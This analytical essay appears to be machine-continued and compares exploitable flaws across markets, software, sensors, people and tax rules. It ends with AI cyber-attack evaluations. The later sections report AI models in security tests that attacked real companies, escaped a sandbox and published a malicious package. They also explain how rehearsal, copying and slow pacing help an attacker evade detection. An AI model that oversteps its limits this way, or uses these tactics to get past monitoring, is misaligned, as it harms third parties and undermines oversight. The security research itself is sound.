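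The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this "suggestive" evidence that the spread of AI made the market more efficient. Their interpretation fits the example above, but more than half of the fall had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of that year. The first figure also covers only one quarter. Something other than AI must have caused much of the earlier decline, though AI may well explain some of the later decline.

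*Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similar decline with TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model that the researchers retrained every week on the latest year of data. Its risk-adjusted returns fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, with no sudden drop when either version of the model became public. Slow adoption could explain the gradual decline, but so could a gradual change in market conditions.

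Real funds provide better evidence than simulated strategies. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, compared American hedge funds that used AI to pick trades with funds that didn't. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), before 2017 the AI funds outperformed the others by about half a percentage point a month, but afterwards the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Funds that had adopted AI early lost their advantage too.

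The example predicts this when research becomes cheaper first for one trader and then for all. However, the AI funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, a little over 1% of American hedge fund assets, so their own trades probably did not close most of the gaps. Other funds may have used similar methods without advertising them, or found the same patterns in older ways.

Language models seem to have started the cycle again. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) estimates that hedge funds that adopted them after ChatGPT's release earned 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points more a year than those that didn't. Smaller and younger funds had no significant gain, perhaps because they lacked the other resources the work requires. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* says that success still depends on data, infrastructure and capital.

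*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that an AI agent could still find abnormal returns from one day to the next, although daily profits from older, well-known patterns had almost vanished by the early 2000s. Better tools may find profitable patterns that earlier searches missed, as with the bugs in Firefox.

The most dramatic estimate of AI's effect comes from a model. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, calculate the half-life of a profitable pattern, the time it takes to lose half its value, as:

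half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the pattern would fade without AI, and δ is the extra rate due to AI. They set θ to 0.012 a month, which alone gives a half-life of 58 months. With AI at what they consider its current level, the half-life is 18 months, so δ must be about 0.027 a month and AI accounts for more than two-thirds of the decay.

Meng and Chen tested the model on simulated data, so the 18-month figure follows from their assumptions rather than from measurement. One assumption is that different firms' AI systems make strongly correlated predictions. Chen, Sialm and Xu found that the returns of AI funds had an average correlation of only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. This doesn't refute the assumption, because correlated predictions don't always produce correlated returns, and an August 2025 draft of the same study had reported the opposite result.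 But nobody has yet shown in real markets that AI shortens the life of a mispricing by nearly as much as the model predicts.

### Openings that AI traders might create

AI traders can also make prices less accurate. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset with a known true value. As AI models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the pricing error instead grew with AI's share of the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI. One model traded in the wrong direction more often than in the right direction.

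Anyone who could plant such comments in a real market could buy the shares for less than they were worth, so the AI traders would have created a flaw instead of removing one. A ship with two GPS receivers has the same problem if both accept the same false signal. The simulation made mispricing more likely than it would be in most markets, because the comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate and no sceptical human was there to buy. Still, the result suggests that differences in how traders search for flaws matter more than the number of traders searching.

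Easy profits can also survive if the searchers stop competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated traders trained by trial and error learned to keep their profits high by holding back, without any agreement or communication. In the earlier example, if the seven traders each bought 5,000 shares instead of 10,000, they would leave a gap of $6.50 instead of $3, and each would make $32,500 instead of $30,000 before costs. Such restraint is normally hard to sustain because any one trader could make more by buying extra shares.

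### Errors that nobody can profit from

Real arbitrage usually requires money and carries risk, unlike the textbook version, as Shleifer and Vishny (1997) point out in *The Limits of Arbitrage*. The specialists who do it are also mostly investing other people's money. Suppose a fund buys shares at $80 because it correctly believes that they are worth $100, and the price then falls to $60. The gap between price and value has doubled to $40, but the fund's clients see a 25% loss and ask for their money back. The fund has to sell at $60, which pushes the price further from the true value. Arbitrage can therefore fail to correct prices when they are most wrong.

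A mispricing can even be obvious to everyone. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of Palm, its handheld computer business, on the stock market. Slashdot's *A Tour Through History's Most Entertaining Price Anomalies* puts Palm's value after the first day at about $53 billion. 3Com still owned 94% of Palm, a stake worth about $50 billion, yet 3Com's shares fell 21% that day. The whole of 3Com was then worth less than its stake in Palm, which implied that the rest of the company had a negative value.

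Palm's share price was plainly wrong, but it was hard to make money from it. In principle, a trader could have bought 3Com shares, whose owners expected to receive Palm shares later, and sold Palm short. However, Lamont and Thaler (2003) found that Palm shares were expensive or impossible to borrow for the short sale. Suppose a parent company's share trades at $80 and entitles its owner to a subsidiary's share that trades at $100. The apparent profit is $20, but if borrowing the subsidiary's share until the exchange costs $25, the trade loses $5. According to the paper's abstract, options prices showed that such costs had eliminated the exploitable profit.

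Traders can sometimes get around these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes traders with little capital who research overvalued companies and publish what they find. If they convince existing shareholders to sell, the price falls, so the traders don't need enough money to move it themselves.

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky calls a system inexploitable if nobody can beat it for profit, and adequate if it does its job well. Quotables' *What capitalism is good at* (2018) collects the relevant passages. Markets for heavily traded stocks are about as close to inexploitable and adequate as human institutions get, and Yudkowsky writes that anyone who thinks they see an opportunity there is probably mistaken. By contrast, if every house in a city is 30% too expensive, people who know this can refuse to buy, but they can't easily borrow a house, sell it and buy it back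 later, so their knowledge has little effect on the price and the error may last for years.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons why a system can stay bad even when many people know it is bad. The people who make a decision may not be the ones who benefit from it, as when a hospital manager buys software that only the nurses use. Customers may be unable to tell which product is better, so nobody earns more by making a better one. Or everybody may be stuck with an arrangement that no one can improve by changing alone, such as an old technical standard.

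In such a system, the absence of easy profits is very weak evidence about how many flaws there are, and it may also be weak evidence about what a capable agent could do there. The seller of an overpriced house benefits from the high price even though a trader can't exploit it. Similarly, an agent with a goal other than trading profit might be able to use flaws that every trader has sensibly ignored.

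### When competition removes flaws

Competition removes flaws best where many people are searching, they quickly learn whether they were right, and success pays well enough to cover the cost of failures. It also requires that exploiting a flaw helps to close it. Shares in a large American company meet all these conditions. The reward is often too low for small or illiquid stocks, and the traders who found the Palm mispricing couldn't act on it.

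Popular software meets most of these conditions because many people search it for flaws, they can test attacks quickly on private copies, and good exploits sell for high prices. An obscure program in a cheap gadget may have nobody searching it, at least until AI makes the search worthwhile.

Once ten traders have exploited the same mispricing, almost no profit is left for an eleventh, but any number of attackers can break into different computers through the same software flaw, because using the flaw does not fix it. Theft from a smart contract is more like trading, since it removes the money, but an identical contract elsewhere is still vulnerable. Traders also reveal some of what they know whenever they move a price, while a careful attacker may reveal nothing for months.

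Therefore, while more competition among traders makes prices more accurate, more competition among attackers makes software safer only if it leads a defender to notice and fix the flaw. Bug bounties supply some of the missing incentive, but only where the software's owner or someone else will pay for them.

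## What the cases share, and whether one weak point is enough

Competition removes errors from a stock market but not from a cheap gadget, and the other systems differ just as widely. The table compares all eight systems by how common exploitable flaws are, the consequences of a failed attempt, who else is looking for flaws, how quickly flaws disappear, and how much someone can gain from one flaw.

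| System | How common flaws are | Cost of a failed attempt | Other searchers | Speed of closing | Yield of one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulators | Errors in 0.5% to 18% of recorded episodes; exploitable share unknown | Almost nothing | Nobody during a run | Between runs, once researchers notice | A high score, usually useless elsewhere |
| Open-source software | 0.05 to 0.44 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines; serious ones far rarer | Almost nothing on a private copy | Many, often with the same AI tools | Weeks for serious bugs, often longer | Little alone; up to millions of dollars for a full exploit |
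| Unpatched systems | 16 known exploited flaws to patch at the median organisation | Usually low, though the victim may notice | Criminals and governments | A third closed in a week, 9% open after a year | Access to one victim, repeatable on others |
| Smart contracts | About 1 in 1,425 recent tokens, from two finds | Nothing on a copy, a small fee on the real blockchain | Thieves and white hats | Often never, because most code is permanent | $49,000 for the median theft, over $100 million for a few |
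| Sensors | Nearly all civil satellite receivers; one car model in four for altered signs | Equipment, presence nearby and a risk of being traced | Mostly militaries | Years, often by replacing equipment | One vehicle, or every receiver in range |
| People | 2% to 31% click, depending on the lure | Cents by email, more by phone | Many scammers | Training barely helps; better procedures do | Usually one account, sometimes a large payment |
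| Tax and financial rules | Unknown; Britain countered 572 disclosed schemes in six years | Fees, interest and penalties, often years later | Advisers and tax authorities | Years, and some users lobby against it | A saving every year for every user |
| Markets | Many small errors, few that pay after costs | Research costs and trading losses | Many well-funded traders | Trading itself narrows the error | Less for each additional trader |

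We can't use the estimates of how common flaws are to rank the systems, because lines of code, tokens and employees aren't comparable units. It is easier to compare how much an attacker loses by failing. The loss is almost nothing when the attacker can practise on an exact copy, as with simulators, downloaded programs and smart contracts, but nobody can copy an employee, a judge or a stock market. An attacker who wants to practise on one of these needs a model of it, and will then have the same problem as the roboticists, whose policies often exploited something that existed only in the model.

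In about half of the systems, most of the flaws are already public. Anyone can look up which flaws attackers use against unpatched machines, the format of a civil GPS signal, which emails get the most clicks, and how the Double Irish worked, so a better search for new flaws adds little in these systems. The work of using a flaw is what holds attackers back, such as finding out who still has it, getting a transmitter within range or defending a tax scheme in court. AI that makes this work cheaper could matter more than AI that discovers new flaws. AI has already cut the cost of phishing emails to less than a dollar per click.

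Flaws also stay open longest where whoever could fix them doesn't pay for the damage. The security engineer Ross Anderson gives the example of cash machines in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, the American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Makers of unsupported routers similarly have little reason to fix them, and companies that save tax through a loophole have little reason to help close it.

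### The argument from the weakest point

So far the comparison has been about typical flaws, but an attacker may not care what is typical, because one way in is enough. If so, the average density of flaws matters less than the weakest point. Anderson compared defending a modern information system to defending the Wild West, where "the men in black hats can strike anywhere" and the men in white hats have to defend everywhere.

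He supported this with a calculation. Suppose a product like Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and any particular bug takes an average of a billion hours of testing to turn up. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. A government defender has 10 million hours a year. The chance that the defender finds any particular bug in *T* hours is:

1 − e<sup>−*T*/1,000,000,000</sup>

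Anderson writes that a defender who works 10,000 times as hard as the attacker finds 100,000 bugs in a year and has a 10% chance of having found the one the attacker found. His own inputs give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so the example is even worse for the defender than he claimed.

But the result depends on all bugs being equally hard to find. Suppose instead that 10,000 of them turn up after an average of 10 million hours each, and that nobody ever finds the rest. The attacker still finds about one bug a year, but the defender now has a 63% chance of finding the same one that year, and will find practically all 10,000 within ten years. The duplicate reports to the Linux kernel's developers suggest that some real bugs are much easier to find than others. Anderson's defender is therefore probably better off than the calculation implies, at least against an attacker with similar tools.

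Anderson also considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender makes. A single change that removes many bugs at once, such as a compiler that prevents a whole class of memory errors, is more promising. Mozilla's redesign of Firefox, which blocked a family of sandbox escapes, worked this way. Another option is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all its bugs, though Anderson doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience.

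Economists use "weakest link" in a more specific sense. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer studied how people's contributions to something they all share depend on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this to computer systems, using city walls as an example. A city's safety might depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall (the weakest link), or on the highest of several walls (the best shot). If three builders put in 10, 10 and 1 units of effort, the city's protection is 21 under total effort, 1 under weakest link and 10 under best shot.

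In the weakest-link case, the builder who gains least from safety, relative to the cost of building, sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from building higher than the lowest point. Varian showed that when builders' costs differ, adding more builders makes a weakest-link system less reliable and a total-effort system more reliable. This should worry a company that lets hundreds of suppliers into its network.

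However, the model doesn't imply that attackers always win. Varian also considered one attacker and one defender, where the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. The attacker gives up if the defender's cost of effort, relative to what the defender could lose, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to the possible gain. The defender then makes just enough effort to deter the attacker. Otherwise, the defender has to make the maximum effort. In this model, an AI tool that halves both sides' costs would leave the same side ahead, because the balance shifts only when one side's costs fall proportionally more than the other's.

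### Any victim or a particular one

Suppose an attack works on one target in 1,000, and an attacker tries it on 1,000 independent targets. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

This helps an attacker who will accept any victim, but one who needs to breach a particular bank still has a 0.1% chance. The 63% applies to a single defender only if breaching any one of the 1,000 targets gives the attacker what they want, as it might with 1,000 laptops on one company's network.

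Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, objects that the weakest-link argument can't apply to everybody. The internet had about two billion users, and even two million criminals would have been outnumbered a thousand to one, so most users could never face an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Most people ignore most security advice, yet they aren't robbed every day. Herley explains that a criminal has to profit on average, after covering the cost of failed attacks.

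Low density makes this hard because the criminal first has to find the people worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts, the criminal has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By Herley's figures, even after decades of medical research, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among people with breast cancer as among people without it. Most profitable victims therefore escape because the criminal can't reliably tell them from the unprofitable ones.

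*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes the same point about passwords. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than they are worth. A criminal who attacks everyone at once faces the combined effort of all the defenders, so the average density of flaws still matters.

Herley accepts that the older argument holds again if an attack costs nothing, and AI is pushing some costs toward zero. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a model by Carlini and colleagues in which the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. In an invented example, an obscure program has 200 users worth $50 each to an attacker, or $10,000 in total. A criminal would lose money on an exploit that cost $50,000 to develop but profit from one that cost $2,000.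 As exploits get cheaper, programs that were safe because nobody bothered to attack them could become targets.

Finding a flaw is only part of what an attacker has to do, though. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Better search for software flaws doesn't increase the supply of accomplices, which Herley argues limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

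### Goals that need several flaws

Exploiting one weak point may not be enough to reach an attacker's goal. If the goal requires four steps in a row, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds only 0.16% of the time (0.2<sup>4</sup>). With 1,000 such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one works is again about 80%. Several layers of defence therefore protect well against an attacker with a few routes but poorly against one with thousands, provided the routes are independent.

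In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects that the saying "attackers need only one flaw" makes every defence that doesn't remove flaws look pointless. Some defences help without reducing the density of flaws. A sandbox forces the attacker to find another flaw, storing passwords only in scrambled form makes a stolen database less valuable, and monitoring limits how long an intruder can stay.

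AI systems are getting better at completing long chains of attack steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all the steps in three of its ten attempts. The Decoder reports that a later version did so in six out of ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to produce this doubling. A small gain in reliability can therefore remove much of the protection that a long chain provides.

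In practice the steps aren't independent. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined published vulnerabilities into 1,148 simulated company networks, each with three machines that an AI agent had to break into in order. The best of four models, Kimi-K3, got into the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. If each step had independently had a 73.8% chance of success, only 40% of runs would have reached all three. Runs that got past the first machine succeeded at each later step about 87% of the time, perhaps because they tended to be in easier networks. Multiplying single-step success rates can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

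The later machines still stopped many attacks. Across the four models, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got into the first machine failed to reach the end. The researchers also helped the models a lot by telling them which services and known vulnerabilities to attack. When Kimi-K3 had only the network's entry address and its objective, as many real attackers do at first, it succeeded in 15.4% of runs. And every network was known to be breakable, like the robbed contracts in SCONE-bench.

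### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The 63% figure assumes that success on one target is unrelated to success on the next. Real targets often run the same software, so an attack works on all of them or none. Suppose again that there are 1,000 targets and each has a 0.1% chance of being vulnerable, but that they come in groups with identical software:

| Independent groups | Targets in each group | Chance of at least one success | Average targets lost if there is one |
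|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The attacker breaks into one target on average in every row. Identical software makes break-ins rarer but much larger. It is therefore the best case for an attacker who wants to disable a whole network, but an attacker who needs only a single way in does best when the machines are all different.

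The outcomes of repeated attempts on one target can be linked too. If one target in 1,000 has a certain flaw, trying the same exploit 1,000 times on a single randomly chosen target still has only a 0.1% chance of success. A thousand copies of one AI model might not do much better than a few, because they will tend to try the same ideas. In the HoF-Bench test, even ten different models all missed the same 11 vulnerabilities. Attackers and defenders both gain more from varied tools than from more copies of the same one.

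### Defenders who react

An attacker in the real world may get caught before finding the opening. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that a failed attempt leads to capture. If nothing else ends the search, the chance of success before capture is:

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*)

With *s* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.01, this is about 9%, and the search lasts an average of 91 attempts. Without detection, success is certain if the attacker can keep making independent attempts forever. The other rows show how much the answer moves:

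| Situation | Success per attempt | Capture per failure | Success before capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection, unlimited attempts | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Detection that rarely works | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| The example above | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Detection that often works | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| An exploit already rehearsed on a copy | 50% | 1% | 99% |

The main difference between most real systems and a simulator is that real systems can catch an attacker. In a simulator the chance of capture is zero, so even an extremely rare flaw is enough for a program that can make millions of attempts. Elsewhere the attacker's prospects depend on how common flaws are relative to alarms, so ten times as many flaws don't help if alarms also become ten times as likely.

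The difference shrinks when the attacker can rehearse on a private copy, where failed attempts set off no alarm. The real system may then take only a few attempts. Spreading attempts over months can also help, because alarms often react to many attempts in a short time. This might lower the chance of capture from 1% to 0.1% and raise the chance of success from 9% to 50%, but it also gives the owner months longer to install a fix.

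Copying helps an AI agent because the search can continue after one copy is captured. If ten copies use unconnected accounts and each has a 9% chance of success before capture, at least one succeeds about 61% of the time. This assumes that the defender learns nothing from the first capture. If the first capture lets the defender recognise and block the other nine copies, which may be easy because they are identical, the chance is close to 9% again.

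Tests of AI attackers usually leave out detection. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Separately, AISI used AI agents to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, and its more advanced monitoring flagged the agents' repeated attempts to assume credentials. Jiang and colleagues found that when a network grew from about 7 visible machines to about 50, Kimi-K3's success rate fell by only 10.6 percentage points, but it issued 70% more commands, each of which would give the defender of a monitored network another chance to notice the attack.

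### Break-ins at real companies

In 2026 some AI models accidentally carried out this kind of search on real companies. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, which happened while its models were taking security tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet, and they attacked real systems.

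The models exploited ordinary weaknesses, typically weak passwords and services that required no login, and used no complex vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers the three incidents known by July. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, a research model that had lost contact with its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

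The one in 9,000 figure doesn't measure the density of flaws, because the model was looking for its hidden text and didn't examine every target thoroughly. It could easily have missed other openings. Anthropic also didn't choose these cases at random. It found the first three by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, most of which gave the model no reason to attack anything real. The incidents do show that a model can get into some ordinary companies with basic methods, even when it isn't trying to attack a real company.

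The cases also suggest that the chance of being caught can be very low. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed anything. Claude Mythos 5, the model with the most failures, planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the repository that supplies most Python software. It settled on the plan within its first 70 actions, but needed more than 1,300 further actions to get the package published. It kept going through repeated failures as it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one.

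PyPI's automated defences removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check whether they are dangerous. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. This is a fairly clear example of a weakest link, because the tool that created the opening was meant to make others safer. But the quick removal also supports Gaynor's point, since it limited the damage without preventing the break-in.

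Mythos 5 mostly reasoned as though the internet was part of the test, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless, though in later experiments the model mostly stopped when told unambiguously that the system was real. The risk of punishment won't deter an agent that treats the real world as a consequence-free simulator, so the defender has to rely on blocking or detecting it.

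Other incidents that summer show that the weaknesses aren't always so simple, or the victims so unaware. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a test environment and had then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test. AISI's security team noticed the unusual data transfers, so good monitoring can detect such activity. Strong models can also exploit rare flaws, but they don't need to when a company has weak passwords and no monitoring.

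### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The best argument that AI favours attackers is that they lose less from its mistakes than defenders do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents don't need to be expert hackers, because when attempts are cheap, a few successes pay for all the failures. A failed exploit may cost a few dollars, while a faulty patch can stop a hospital's computers from working. Defenders therefore have to check AI's work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the lack of standard quality checks makes AI tools hard to adopt in critical sectors.

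Checking proposed fixes is expensive, as is checking AI bug reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new vulnerabilities in the fixes they offer to maintainers. The attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defences caught only around 62% of the attempts.

Organisations with old systems and little money bear the greatest burden. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes them as facing stronger attackers while being unable to adopt AI defences. A town council, for example, can't benefit from better defensive tools if it has nobody to install them.

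The best argument for defenders is that they can stop work earlier and share the result. An attacker needs a working exploit, but a maintainer can fix a bug without checking whether it is exploitable, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. Pesoli and colleagues argue that with AI, the defender's early steps take much less effort, including reading unfamiliar code, writing tests and drafting fixes. A few well-funded companies and elite teams like Google's Project Zero used to do most of this work. Defenders can also use private source code and may get the strongest models first, as in Project Glasswing.

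Direct contests between AI attackers and defenders give this some support. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. These rates measure different achievements, so they don't show that the defenders were twice as good. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the sides were equal, and a real company's security team may respond more slowly than an agent in a contest.

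Defenders also lose their advantage if they improve only part of the process. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the attackers who target an unpatched vulnerability as a growing population, and treats finding and patching vulnerabilities as separate bottlenecks. In one scenario, patching improves enough, but attackers outgrow the defenders' ability to discover vulnerabilities. The backlog after the 2026 bug hunts was the opposite problem, because vulnerabilities were found faster than they were patched.

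Each argument fits some systems better than others. AI probably helps defenders more than attackers when the target is a browser with professional maintainers and automatic updates. It probably helps attackers more when the target is a forgotten server or a small company without security staff. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can be a net benefit to security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. That is plausible, but it isn't clear whether they will.

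Changes in which vulnerabilities attackers use could decide between the two arguments. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams) explains why mass attackers have used so few of the available vulnerabilities. Developing an exploit has a large fixed cost, so attackers prefer one easy vulnerability per version of a program and are slow to replace it. Data from two million attack signatures supported these predictions. If AI is removing the fixed cost, attackers should start to use more vulnerabilities per program, adopt new ones sooner, and attack obscure software they used to ignore. VulnCheck's steady count of early attacks suggests this hadn't happened on a large scale by mid-2026.

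It would also help to know how often AI attackers succeed before active defenders catch them, and whether organisations without security staff are installing fixes faster than attackers are adopting exploits for the same flaws. Counts of reported attacks are less useful because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a rise could come from AI helping attackers or from defenders getting better at detecting attacks.
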